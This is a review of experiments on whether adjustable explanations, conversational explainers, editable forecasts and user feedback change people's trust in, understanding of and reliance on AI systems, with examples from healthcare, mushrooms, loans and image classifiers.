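
A much larger experiment measured people's stated trust in a program and whether they handed decisions over to it. In *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026) asked 360 people to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous. During training on five mushrooms, everyone saw a SHAP chart and the program's estimated probability. About half could also change a mushroom's features and see how the chart and the probability changed.

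Participants then saw 20 new mushrooms without any explanation. For each one, they could decide themselves or delegate to the program without seeing its answer. Correct decisions earned 15 points, and wrong ones lost 10 or 25, depending on the group. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues call the share of delegated decisions "demonstrated trust", as distinct from the "perceived trust" that people report. It measures a strict form of reliance, because people delegate before they know what the program would choose.

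Being able to edit the features had no significant effect on satisfaction, perceived trust after training, or delegation. Perceived trust was slightly higher with the static chart (d of about 0.11). With about 180 people per group, the 95% confidence interval rules out an advantage in perceived trust for the editable chart larger than roughly 0.1 standard deviations. The editable version also gave people more information, which makes the lack of benefit more striking.

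After the 20 decisions, the only significant result involving the editable chart was that its effect on perceived trust seemed to depend on the size of the penalty (p = 0.047). Follow-up comparisons between the groups found no significant differences, and a result this close to the threshold, among several tests, could easily be due to chance.

This is the strongest evidence here that an adjustable explanation doesn't automatically raise trust, but it has limits. People could explore the chart on only five mushrooms, and they lost access to it before deciding whether to delegate. The result may not apply to a nurse who can test the diabetes program on the patient in front of her. The measure of perceived trust was also a single question with five possible answers.

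Participants' stated trust also differed from their behaviour. By the end, most said they tended to trust the program, yet they delegated only 35% of the decisions. They were wrong on 44.8% of the mushrooms they classified themselves, while the program was wrong on about 20% of those they gave it. At those rates, participants facing the larger penalty would have lost about 3 points on average for each decision they made themselves and gained about 7 for each one they delegated. Participants needed to rely on the program more, but practice with an editable chart didn't lead them to do so.

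### Editing what an image classifier looks at

In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024), changing the explanation could also change the prediction. The model identifies a bird by matching small patches of a photograph to patches of similar training images. Users could choose which squares of a 7-by-7 grid it compared, then see a new prediction and new matches. This gave them some control over how the model classified that image, but didn't permanently change the model.

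Eighteen participants, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions about whether to accept the program's original prediction. The researchers chose images so that the original prediction was right half the time. Participants were correct in 73.57% of decisions with the editable explanation and 72.68% with the static one. This was not a significant difference, even though the editable version showed them an average of about three predictions per image instead of one.

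In both groups, participants accepted about 40% of the wrong predictions. The results of their edits suggest why editing didn't help:

| Original prediction | After the user's edits | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Stayed the same | 90.80% |
| Right | Changed to a wrong answer | 75.21% |
| Wrong | Stayed the same | 52.55% |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong answer | 62.11% |
| Wrong | Changed to the right answer | 65.43% |

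Participants seem to have treated a stable prediction as a sign that the program was right, which helped them when it was but misled them when it wasn't. When a prediction changed, they became more suspicious of it, even if the original had been correct. A nurse using the diabetes program could make the same mistake. If she tries several small changes and the patient stays in the high-risk category, she may become more confident in the estimate, although it could be based on a wrongly recorded glucose reading that none of her changes affected.

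Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the task left little room for improvement, because the birds were usually large and central and the program was already using the right part of the image. On some images, the program couldn't give the right answer whichever part users selected. Editing might help more with cluttered scenes. The 1,400 decisions came from only 18 people, so they provide much less evidence than one decision each from 1,400 people would.

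### Stepping through a language model's reasoning

The clearest improvement in performance comes from a study of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can write out their reasoning before giving an answer. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 undergraduates to find any errors in ten solutions to school maths problems. One group read the reasoning as ordinary text. The others could use buttons to move through the same reasoning, shown as separate blocks of text, as lines resembling computer code, or as a diagram linking the quantities.

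All three interactive displays helped students judge whether a solution was right or wrong. Students were correct 73.5% of the time with ordinary text, 80.6% with text blocks, 82.5% with code and 85.6% with the diagram. They were also slightly faster with the interactive displays, but the difference was not significant.

These percentages are hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions each student saw contained an error. A student who marked every solution wrong without reading any of them would have scored 90%, higher than all four groups. A better measure is how often students identified the faulty step. They did so for 66.1% of the errors with ordinary text, 79.3% with text blocks, 80.1% with code and 85.2% with the diagram. These gains are substantial, but each student saw only one correct solution, so the study can't show whether the displays also led students to see errors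 in correct solutions.

The paper also reports identical test statistics for judging solutions, locating errors and time taken. Three different measures would almost never produce the same figure, so at least some are probably mistakes. The separate comparisons with ordinary text still support the improvement in locating errors.

The groups in this study received more similar information than those in most of the others, because every group got the same reasoning. But the interactive displays also added a summary of the problem, a colour for each variable, and a layout that kept the question visible beside the solution, all of which a static page could include. The code display's result suggests that these additions mattered, because it beat ordinary text even though it was the only interactive display that didn't reveal the solution one step at a time. Comparing the interactive displays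 with a static page that had the same summary, colours and layout would show how much the buttons contributed.

Even if the buttons helped, they let students control only the pace and presentation of the reasoning. Students could not change the reasoning or ask for a different version. Zhou and colleagues asked students to rate their satisfaction and engagement but did not measure trust.

### The experiments side by side

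| Study | Design | Control offered | Informational parity | Outcome | Result with more control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 199 people, five groups | Change an applicant's details | No | Understanding; trust | Better understanding; no clear change in trust |
| Bove and colleagues | 80 people, four versions | Explore ranked features | Probably not | Understanding; satisfaction | No better understanding; higher satisfaction |
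| Liu and colleagues | 1,296 people per task, six groups | Change inputs or delete words | No | Accuracy; perceived usefulness | No more accurate; more useful in two of three tasks |
| Kölmel and colleagues | 64 people, three groups | Weight or exclude features | Partial | Understanding; satisfaction; frustration | No clear change in understanding or satisfaction; more frustration |
| Aljuneidi and colleagues | 562 people, three versions | Reorder factors or ask questions | Unclear | Fairness; willingness to adopt | No significant change |
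| *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* | 15 people, four groups | Query the explanation | No | Trust | Highest average, but far too few people |
| Abbaspour Onari and colleagues | 360 people, two explanations and two penalties | Edit a mushroom's features during training | No | Perceived trust; delegation | No significant change after training |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 18 people, 1,400 decisions | Choose which parts of an image to compare | No | Accuracy | 73.57%, against 72.68% |
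| Zhou and colleagues | 125 people, four groups | Move through the reasoning | Close, but with added visual aids | Locating errors | 79.3% to 85.2%, against 66.1% |

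## Experiments with explanations given in conversation

With sliders and menus, users have to work out which control matches their question, but a conversational explanation lets them ask it directly, as when the diabetes nurse types "what if her BMI were 28?" *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) argues for conversational explanations because people now encounter AI through talk and text more than through dashboards. Whether users should trust the answers depends on how the system produces them.

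### From question to answer

The simplest systems offer a list of questions as buttons. Each button runs one explanation method, so the system can't misunderstand the user. When users type freely, the system has to interpret what they wrote. Older systems such as TalkToModel turned questions into formal commands and answered from templates. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, cite a best accuracy of 76.8% for turning questions into commands.

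Newer systems use a large language model that can call functions, meaning small programs that compute a prediction or an explanation. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SimXAI*, set out the procedure, which would handle the nurse's question like this:

1. The language model decides whether the question needs a function. If not, it answers from what it learned in training.
2. It picks a function. SimXAI has 11, including ones for "why", "why not" and "what if".
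3. It fills in the inputs, here the patient and a BMI of 28. It searches the earlier conversation to find out who "her" is, and asks the nurse if it can't tell.
4. The function runs the diabetes program with the new BMI and returns a risk of, say, 29%.
5. The language model puts the result into words.

*Redefining Digital Health Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2023) shows a physician using a system of this kind. The language model runs QRisk3, a calculator for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, then reruns it as if the patient's blood pressure were normal.

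### Fluent answers that are wrong

Several of these steps can fail without making the answer sound worse. If the nurse asks why exercise lowered the estimate so little and the language model doesn't call a function, it may give her a sensible medical explanation that isn't based on how the program works.

The language model can also call the wrong function or use the wrong inputs. Barbu and colleagues tested six models on 343 conversational turns about a heart disease program, and the models took exactly the right action in 72% to 90% of them. When the user hadn't named a patient, two of the models sometimes used patient 0 or patient 1 without notifying the user, so a doctor could read an accurate explanation of the wrong patient's risk.

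A system can get the right result and still describe it wrongly. In the nurse's what-if, the program calculated only what it would predict for a patient with a lower BMI, so "Losing weight would cut her risk to 29%" misstates the result. Nguyen and colleagues checked 71 SimXAI answers against the results the functions had returned, and found that 91.5% were faithful on one set of questions and 93.6% on the other. Answers can also be wrong because the system took the wrong action. If a system took the right action 90% of the time and reported the result faithfully 92% of the time, and the two kinds of error were independent, about 83% of its answers would be right (0.90 × 0.92).

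That figure still assumes that the explanation method describes the program correctly, which the SimXAI test doesn't check. A language model could faithfully report a misleading feature attribution.

Barbu and colleagues' own system, the Explainability Assistant, prevents misreporting by never showing the results to the language model. The language model writes only a list of functions to run and a sentence describing what it will do. The hospital's server then runs the functions and displays the results in fixed templates, which also keeps patient records away from the company that supplies the language model. But without the results, the language model can't detect a mistaken call or tailor the answer. One participant observed that the system tended to return a ranked table when asked for the single most important factor.

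*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) uses a questionnaire to ask clinicians whether the system's explanations faithfully represent its reasoning. Users can't judge this just by reading an answer, so the ratings can show only how faithful the explanations seem to clinicians. Testing whether the explanations are accurate requires comparing them with the system's computation.

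### Talking to a human expert

The best-known evidence that conversation raises trust comes from *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, an experiment in which 120 people with no background in explainable AI research looked at explanations of an image classifier. Half saw explanations from LIME, which approximates the classifier around one image with a simpler model, and half saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM. In each half, some participants then discussed an explanation by text with a machine learning expert, whom they believed to be an automatic system. The others read the same material alone for 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation.

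Before and after the conversation, participants saw three classifiers that gave the same answers for five images but different explanations. They chose the one they thought would be most accurate on new images. They also rated the explanation method on seven-point scales.

| Measure | Conversation, before → after | Reading, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Right classifier chosen, LIME | 38% → 53% | 37% → 40% |
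| Right classifier chosen, Grad-CAM | 82% → 92% | 81% → 79% |
| Trust in LIME | 4.15 → 4.92 | 4.37 → 4.36 |
| Trust in Grad-CAM | 4.40 → 5.19 | 4.22 → 4.42 |
| Intention to use LIME | 5.25 → 5.83 | 5.73 → 5.27 |
| Intention to use Grad-CAM | 5.52 → 6.08 | 5.45 → 5.33 |

Conversation improved every measure, while reading had little effect on understanding or trust and slightly reduced people's intention to use the explanations. Guessing among the three classifiers would be right 33% of the time, so people shown LIME had barely understood it at first.

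Since participants thought they were talking to a machine, human warmth probably doesn't explain the result. But the replies came from someone who understood both the classifier and the explanation method, so the experiment shows what a very good chatbot might achieve. Participants in the conversations also got information that the readers didn't. Many of their questions were about basics, such as what a deep learning model is or what the colours in a heatmap mean, and a page of written answers might have helped too.

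The trust questions were about the explanation method, not the classifier. The researchers also picked images for which the better classifiers had more sensible explanations, to make the test fair. On ordinary images, greater trust in LIME or Grad-CAM might not be justified.

### Replacing the expert with a language model

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, repeated the test with language models instead of the expert. They split sixty people evenly between reading alone, talking to the existing model LLaVA-1.5, and talking to a version trained further on conversations it had generated itself. A separate program had filtered out many of the false statements in those conversations.

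Averaged over four explanation methods, trust rose by 0.88 points with the further-trained model, 0.30 with plain LLaVA-1.5 and 0.03 with reading. The share of right choices rose by 21, 8 and 2 percentage points, respectively. Each group had only five people per method, so the results for individual methods are very uncertain.

Three annotators then checked 30 answers from each model. On average, they rated 83% of the further-trained model's answers as factually correct, compared with 72% of LLaVA-1.5's. Trust rose most with the more accurate model, and rose considerably, even though about one in six of its answers was wrong. The study doesn't show whether people noticed the errors.

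Some questions also needed a computation that neither model seems to have been able to run. Of the 358 questions people asked, 103 went beyond the explanation on the screen. One person asked how the image should be classified if important parts of the animal were blocked. Answering that for this classifier requires running it on the altered image, and a language model that has only a description of the classifier can at best make a plausible guess.

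### A dashboard against a chat assistant

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) describes a larger experiment that compared conversation with another interactive display instead of a static page. People judged ten loan applications, first alone and then after seeing advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The original design had 245 people in four groups. The first saw only the advice. The second also had a dashboard with five explanation methods under separate tabs. The third used the same five methods through a chat assistant with buttons and menus, and the fourth used a version of that assistant that steered the chat towards the features each person had called most important. The researchers later added 61 people whose assistant ran on the language model GPT-4 and accepted typed questions.

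| Average | Advice only | Dashboard | Button chat | Steered chat | Language-model chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final decisions that matched the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Wrong first choice, switched to right advice | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Right first choice, kept despite wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
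| Minutes taken | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

Explanations in any form made people follow the AI more, including when it was wrong. When the AI disagreed with their right answers, people with the language model kept only 11% of those answers, significantly fewer than people with the dashboard. People who saw no explanation kept roughly five times that share. This measure is crude because each person had at most three chances to resist wrong advice. Accuracy hardly changed overall, since gains on some applications offset losses on others.

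According to the paper's abstract, the chat assistant led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but the paper's statistical tests found no significant difference in either. *Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility* (Aishwarya, 2023), a thesis on the original 245 participants, reports the same result. Groups differed on only one of three trust scales, which covers how understandable and predictable the system seems. People with the dashboard or either button-based chat scored higher on it than people who saw only the advice.

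People using the language model did significantly worse than the other explanation groups on an objective measure of understanding. The measure compared the three features that mattered most to a person's own decision with the features that SHAP ranked highest for the AI, so someone who understood the AI perfectly but disagreed with it would also score badly.

He and colleagues suspect that fluent answers strengthened the illusion of explanatory depth. That fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it directly. People may also have deferred simply because they had just read several paragraphs about the AI's conclusion. A newer model than GPT-4 would probably make fewer mistakes in its answers, but it might also be more persuasive when the underlying advice is wrong.

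### Predicting what the model will do

Asking people to predict a model's output is a more direct test of understanding. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, did this with a program that classifies people as earning more or less than $50,000 a year. Participants first guessed the answers for ten people, which gave a baseline for intuition alone. They then studied further cases with explanations before predicting the program's output for the same ten people.

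One group clicked on questions, such as which attributes mattered most, and the answers appeared in a chat window. The other group got all the same explanations at once in a report, arranged in the same order as the questions, so the two groups had access to nearly the same information. No language model was involved.

The groups started out about equally good, but the chat group predicted the program significantly better at the end. The size of the difference follows from the reported test statistic, U = 998, and the group sizes of 54 and 53:

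1 − 998 / (54 × 53) ≈ 0.65

A randomly chosen person from the chat group would therefore outscore one from the report group about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The chat group didn't feel they understood the program any better and weren't more confident in their predictions. By contrast, fluent conversation in He and colleagues' study may have made people more willing to defer without improving what they knew.

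In the chat group, people who asked more about individual features tended to understand the program better (correlation 0.51). But both the best and worst performers rated questions about changing a single feature as the least useful, so these ratings would have been a poor guide to which questions to include.

The main weakness is that Mindlin and colleagues analysed only 107 of the 200 people they recruited. They excluded, among others, people who justified their predictions with "work-life balance", an irrelevant attribute added as an attention check. Some of these people may have been paying attention but misunderstood the program, and leaving them out could distort a comparison of understanding.

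An experiment with a language model found no such advantage. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) asked 42 people to predict bicycle rentals with help from a deliberately flawed prediction model. Everyone saw charts of how each feature affected the model's predictions. One group could also question a language model that had access to the prediction model, while the other had a fixed list of questions and answers on how to read the charts. Participants practised on 16 cases with feedback, then made new predictions without the language model or the list.

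The conversation group answered 50% of questions about the model correctly, compared with 47% for the fixed-list group, and identified 34% of the model's weak spots, compared with 31%. The conversation group's predictions were off by 101 rentals on average, compared with 98 for the fixed-list group and 121 for the model. None of the differences between the groups was significant. People made only modest use of either kind of help, although they spent 74 minutes on the study.

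Kruschel and colleagues are too confident in doubting that a much larger sample would change this. The estimated effect on understanding of the model was about d = 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.45 to 0.75, so a useful benefit is still possible. They also measured trust but haven't yet reported those results.

### Clinicians questioning a prediction

Evidence from clinicians is much more limited. Barbu and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Samimi and colleagues in which 30 healthcare professionals used a system that combined charts with conversation to explain diabetes risk. The professionals reported that conversation gave them a clearer understanding, and that links to scientific evidence helped them judge how far to trust the system. However, the study did not compare the system with a dashboard that gave the same explanations.

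In 2026, Barbu and colleagues compared their conversational Explainability Assistant with an ordinary dashboard. Both explained a heart disease program that was right for 80% of test patients, and both offered SHAP, counterfactuals and what-if changes. Ten people with healthcare backgrounds, many of them students, tried both tools. The researchers discarded five responses that showed signs of AI use or other cheating for the payment, so the results come from five people.

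The typical participant rated the assistant two points out of five higher than the other interface for ease of use, clarity and understanding, but no higher for trust. The participant with the most clinical experience rated the two the same. All three interviewees wanted a single tool that combined the two interfaces.

Each interface left something unclear. When asked which feature mattered most for one patient, all five people using the dashboard named the feature that mattered most across all patients, because the two charts sat next to each other. With the assistant, four of the five answered correctly. But when asked what model made the predictions, one participant named Gemini, the language model running the chat, instead of the heart disease classifier. Someone who makes that mistake may trust or distrust a risk estimate because of their experience with chatbots.

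### Control, information or fluency

Conversational explanations could help because people choose what to see, get more information, or find fluent answers convincing. Each comparison changes a different combination of these factors.

| Comparison | More information | More choice of what to see | Free-form answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*: expert or reading | Yes | Yes | Yes |
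| Zhang and colleagues: language model or reading | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mindlin and colleagues: buttons or full report | No | Yes | No |
| He and colleagues: button chat or dashboard | No | Little | No |
| He and colleagues: language model or button chat | Some | Some | Yes |
| Kruschel and colleagues: language model or fixed answers | Some | Yes | Yes |
| Barbu and colleagues: assistant or dashboard | Little | Little | Mostly no |

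The two studies with the largest gains in trust changed several things at once. The information people received probably accounts for much of the gains, because many of the questions were about basics.

Mindlin and colleagues provide the best evidence that choice itself can improve understanding, but their chat group saw explanations one at a time while the report group saw them all together. Seeing less information at once may have helped more than choosing did. A study could separate these two effects by adding a third group in which each person sees the sequence of answers that someone in the chat group requested.

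He and colleagues' button chat gave people the same explanations as the dashboard and about as much choice. It took people 18 minutes longer and made no significant difference to understanding, trust or reliance, so putting explanations in a chat window seems to add little by itself. Their language-model group comes closest to a test of fluency. People in that group kept fewer of their correct first choices than people with the button chat (11% against 23%), but He and colleagues don't report that difference as significant.

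In a study with 30 people, Nguyen and colleagues used SimXAI in place of the part of TalkToModel that interprets questions and words answers, and left the explanation methods unchanged. People completed tasks more accurately and in fewer turns with SimXAI. Both versions were conversational, so the study shows that better language handling can help, but not that conversation is better than a static display.

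None of the experiments in the table reports how much control people felt they had, so they can't show that conversation raises trust by making people feel in control. Being able to type any question might give people that feeling, but a blank text box doesn't show what the system can do. Two of Barbu and colleagues' interviewees missed being able to see their earlier questions and to distinguish questions about one patient from questions about the model.

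## Experiments in which users adjust the AI's output or correct the model

When a nurse questions a chatbot about her patient's diabetes risk, the chatbot's estimate usually stays the same. Decision control would let her change that estimate, and model control would let her change the program that produced it. Some experiments on these controls have found larger effects than most experiments on adjustable explanations, but the controls sometimes raise trust and sometimes lower it.

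### Forecasts that people could change slightly

Algorithm aversion is people's tendency to avoid a program once they learn that it makes mistakes, even if their own are bigger. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would use an imperfect program if they could change its forecasts. In the first experiment, 288 people predicted the maths test percentiles of 20 real high school students. They had nine pieces of information about each student and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could also use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

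Three of the four groups had to decide in advance whether to use the model's forecasts for all 20 students or their own. In the group that couldn't change the model's forecasts, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% in a group that could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% in a group that could replace any 10 of the 20. These two groups also predicted more accurately, because more of their members used the model.

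The remaining group saw the model's forecast for each student and could use it or ignore it. Their predictions ended up 8.2 percentiles from the model's on average. The group that couldn't change the forecasts also made their own predictions, without seeing the model's, and these were 18.7 percentiles away. Just seeing the forecast first seems to have moved people's predictions closer to it.

In a second experiment, with 816 people recruited online, Dietvorst and colleagues varied how far people could move each forecast.

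| Largest change allowed | People who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

The size of the permitted change made little difference, but with just over 200 people in each group, the true share could still be up to about 12 percentage points lower with the narrowest limit than with the widest.

Under the narrowest limit, moving each forecast by 2 percentiles could also change the bonus by ten cents at most, because the bonus changed by ten cents for every five percentiles of average error. People who chose the model under this limit moved its forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily a lot. Participants' choices fit that conclusion, but the experiments didn't measure how much control participants felt they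 had.

A third experiment, with 818 people, tested what happens after people have used the model and seen its errors. The researchers assigned each person one of three methods for making ten forecasts: using the model's forecasts unchanged, moving them by up to 10 percentiles, or changing them freely. People who could make changes were more satisfied with the process, and the 10-percentile group was about as satisfied as the group with no limit. Everyone then learned how far off their forecasts had been and chose a method for ten more.

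Of the participants who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts, 30% now chose to use them unchanged, compared with 12% of those who hadn't been able to. The first group also had more confidence in the model relative to themselves. Control may have improved their opinion of the model, but the other group had made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they hadn't learned how inaccurate their predictions were. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the difference.

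In the second round, groups that could choose to make limited changes to the model's forecasts had smaller errors than groups that could choose to make unlimited changes. People who relied only on their own forecasts did worst, with an average error of 24.5 percentiles, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model's forecasts unchanged.

The effect also occurred with human forecasts. In a further experiment, letting people adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose an algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's from 21% to 41%. People may find it easier to commit to fallible advice, whether from an algorithm or a person, if they can change it a little.

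The diabetes nurse can look at the program's estimate, think about the patient and then decide, much like the people who could use the forecasts freely, so she doesn't face the choice that these people did. The experiments are therefore better evidence against making a program's recommendations binding than for giving her another control over a program she can already overrule.

### Adjustable recommendations combined with explanations

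*Decision control and explanations in human-AI collaboration* (Westphal, Vössing and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments that studied both. Letting people adjust the system's recommendations increased their trust, their sense of understanding the system, and how far they followed its recommendations.

Explanations helped people retrace the system's reasoning but also made the task more complex, as cognitive load theory would predict. Whether an explanation helped depended on how well the person could handle complex tasks, and a poorly suited explanation could reduce both trust and compliance.

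A hospital that adds an override button and a detailed chart in the same update could therefore see no change in trust because the two had opposite effects. It would learn more by introducing them separately.

### Control by the user or by a colleague

Users may also feel safer if someone else has control. In *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026) asked 181 people to imagine being team leaders choosing a new employee. For each of three invented applicants, participants scored the person's fit for the job, saw a recommendation from a fictional AI system, and gave a final score. The researchers then calculated the weight of advice, which is 0 when a participant ignores the recommendation and 1 when they adopt it.

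| What people could do or were told | Average weight of advice | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| See the recommendation only | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Set the system's priorities first | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| A colleague had used the system to reach the recommendation | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| An experienced colleague had verified the recommendation | 0.33 | 0.47 |

After a correction for multiple comparisons, only verification by a colleague produced a significantly higher weight than the recommendation alone. But the average for user control was almost the same as for verification, and a direct test of user control against the two colleague conditions found a difference of only 0.01, so these results don't show that verification works better than user control.

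The very low average for the first group may also be partly due to how weight was measured. If every weight had been between 0 and 1, a group averaging 0.06 could have had a standard deviation of at most about 0.24. The actual standard deviation was 0.64, so some people must have had weights well outside that range. This happens easily when the first score is close to the recommendation. Someone who gives an applicant 70, sees a recommendation of 71 and settles on 68 has a weight of −2. With only three applicants per person, a few such cases could lower the average considerably.

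The direct control was a placebo, because Zysk and colleagues had written all the recommendations in advance. People could only appear to change them, for instance by telling the system to give more weight to work experience or communication skills. Everyone could also choose any final score, so even the first group had decision control. Zysk and colleagues point out that Westphal and colleagues used a similar arrangement as their *high*-control condition, so "more control" means different things in the two studies' results.

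### Correcting the program's mistakes

Feedback gives people influence over later outputs, but it also requires them to look for errors. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, asked 153 people to check a simulated program that drew boxes around human faces in photographs. The program made errors in 18 of the 90 photographs each person saw.

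About half the participants could delete wrong boxes and draw missing ones. The researchers told them that the program would learn from these corrections between rounds. The others only marked each result as right or wrong and believed that their answers would go to the researchers. The experiment also varied the program's accuracy, which rose from 70% to 90% over three rounds, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%.

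In an experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues, people who corrected the program trusted it less and thought it was less accurate, whether or not it improved. The difference in trust was about 0.45 standard deviations, close to a medium effect. The researchers had expected corrections to raise trust when the program improved and lower it otherwise, because people in human teams trust a decision less if they give their views and the leader ignores them.

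Honeycutt and colleagues think the corrections made errors more memorable. Fixing a box took effort, while accepting a correct one took almost none, so people spent more of their time on the program's failures.

These two groups differed both in what they did and in whether they thought the program was learning. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, separated the effects of these two differences. They kept the accuracy at 80%, reused data from two of the original groups and added two new groups, for 107 people in total. Telling people that the program was learning from them made no significant difference to trust or perceived accuracy. People who redrew boxes had a more negative view of how the program had changed than those who only marked results as right or wrong.

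The paper's abstract reports that giving feedback lowered trust, but in this experiment the difference was not significant. The experiment doesn't refute the 2020 result either, because with about 53 people making corrections and 53 not, it could reliably detect only effect sizes of about 0.54 or more, and the 2020 effect was smaller.

Honeycutt and colleagues then tried a task in which feedback was more subjective. A program decided whether passages came from history or computer science textbooks and highlighted the five words that had most influenced its decision. Some people gave no feedback, some corrected the program's decisions and rated the highlighted words, and some also chose better words. Neither kind of feedback had a significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy in an online experiment with 144 people or a repeat with 94 students.

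The researchers suggest that choosing words feels like teaching the program one's own way of thinking, while redrawing a box feels like cleaning up after it. That is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways. For example, only the text program explained its decisions. The text experiments had only about 48 and 31 people per group, respectively, so they could have missed an effect as large as the one found in 2020.

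In both text experiments, participants thought the program became more accurate over time, although it didn't. This happened even in the group that gave no feedback, so it can't be because they believed the program was learning from them. Participants may have been getting used to the program's reasoning.

### When the chance to give feedback raised trust

*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) found almost the opposite in two experiments with 180 people each. Participants imagined sorting their boss's emails into "hockey" and "baseball" with help from a program. Some saw the three words that had most influenced each of the program's decisions. Separately, the experiments varied the feedback people could give: none, confirming or correcting each label, or naming three words the program should look for.

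The first experiment used a weak program that got 5 of the 20 emails wrong. Being able to give feedback increased trust and willingness to use the program, and reduced frustration. Explanations had the opposite effects. Among people who saw explanations but couldn't give feedback, 73% said they would be frustrated using the program, compared with 23% of those who could suggest words and saw no explanations.

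The second experiment used a program that was about 95% accurate. People were less frustrated overall, but asking them to suggest words without showing them an explanation lowered their trust. They may have wondered why such an accurate program needed so much help, or found it hard to give advice without knowing which words the program already used.

In the content moderation experiment described earlier, *When AI moderates online content*, giving feedback also raised users' trust. Deciding what counts as hate speech takes more judgement than finding a face, so this result fits the idea that people respond better when feedback lets them express their views.

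### What might explain the difference

The main feedback experiments differed in when people had to make an effort and in what they saw afterwards.

| Experiment | When giving feedback took effort | What people saw afterwards | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycutt and colleagues, faces, 2020 | Mostly when the program was wrong | More results, sometimes better | Lower |
| Honeycutt and colleagues, faces, 2026 | Mostly when the program was wrong | More results, no better | No significant difference |
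| Honeycutt and colleagues, texts, 2026 | On right and wrong results | More results, no better | No significant difference |
| Smith-Renner and colleagues, weak program | On every email | No updated results | Higher |
| Smith-Renner and colleagues, strong program | On every email | No updated results | Lower when people suggested words without an explanation |

Almost everyone in these experiments had to notice errors, so noticing them can't be the whole explanation. In the 2020 face experiment, people who made no corrections still marked every result as right or wrong. In the email experiments, all participants told the researchers the correct label for each email. The difference may be that people who corrected boxes focused their effort on the program's mistakes, while people who gave feedback on emails did so for correct answers too.

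The experiments also differed in whether participants saw results after an update. In the email experiment, Smith-Renner and colleagues told participants that the program would use their feedback after the 20th email, then asked about trust without showing any new results. With no new results to disappoint them, participants could imagine an improved program, and those who had given detailed feedback expected more improvement. In the face experiment, participants saw the program keep making obvious errors after each supposed update.

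Seeing feedback take effect wasn't enough to raise trust in the face program experiment, though. People whose program improved from 70% to 90% noticed the improvement, but there was no significant difference in trust between them and the others. Visible progress might matter more when people care about the result or can connect a change to something they did. The 2026 paper cites earlier research in which users who couldn't see meaningful effects from their feedback became more frustrated than if they had been unable to give any.

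The questions about trust also differed. Smith-Renner and colleagues asked whether people would trust the program to sort their boss's emails, a question about future use. Honeycutt and colleagues asked, among other things, whether the system performs reliably, which people would probably answer from what they had just seen.

All of these experiments required feedback on every item. In a clinic, a nurse would usually report only the errors she thought worth reporting. She would have less work, but she would still focus mostly on the program's mistakes.

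### Pathologists refining an image search

*Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (2019), an early medical study, found benefits from letting experts adjust a program's output directly. Carrie Cai and colleagues worked with pathologists who used a program to search for past tissue images resembling a new patient's. The program's measure of similarity didn't always match what mattered for the diagnosis, so the researchers added tools that let pathologists indicate, for example, which part of the image or which medical concept to prioritize.

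Pathologists preferred the new tools to an ordinary search interface. They trusted the algorithm more and found the retrieved images more useful, with no loss of diagnostic accuracy. They also used the tools to test how the algorithm worked and to tell its errors from their own.

Each adjustment took effect immediately, and a pathologist could easily see whether the new images were more relevant. The higher trust could therefore have come from better results as much as from control.

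### Healthcare workers changing the training data

Changing a program's training data has less obvious consequences. In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) built a system that lets healthcare workers improve a program that predicts type 2 diabetes. Users could, for example, drop blood pressure from the inputs or exclude patients over 80, and then retrain the program.

This study varied the explanations users saw while making such changes. One version described the training data, another described the model, and a third described both. In an experiment with 70 healthcare workers, those who saw the third version improved the model most. They also reported a heavier workload, but this did not reduce their trust or understanding. A separate qualitative study with 30 healthcare workers examined the reasons for these results.

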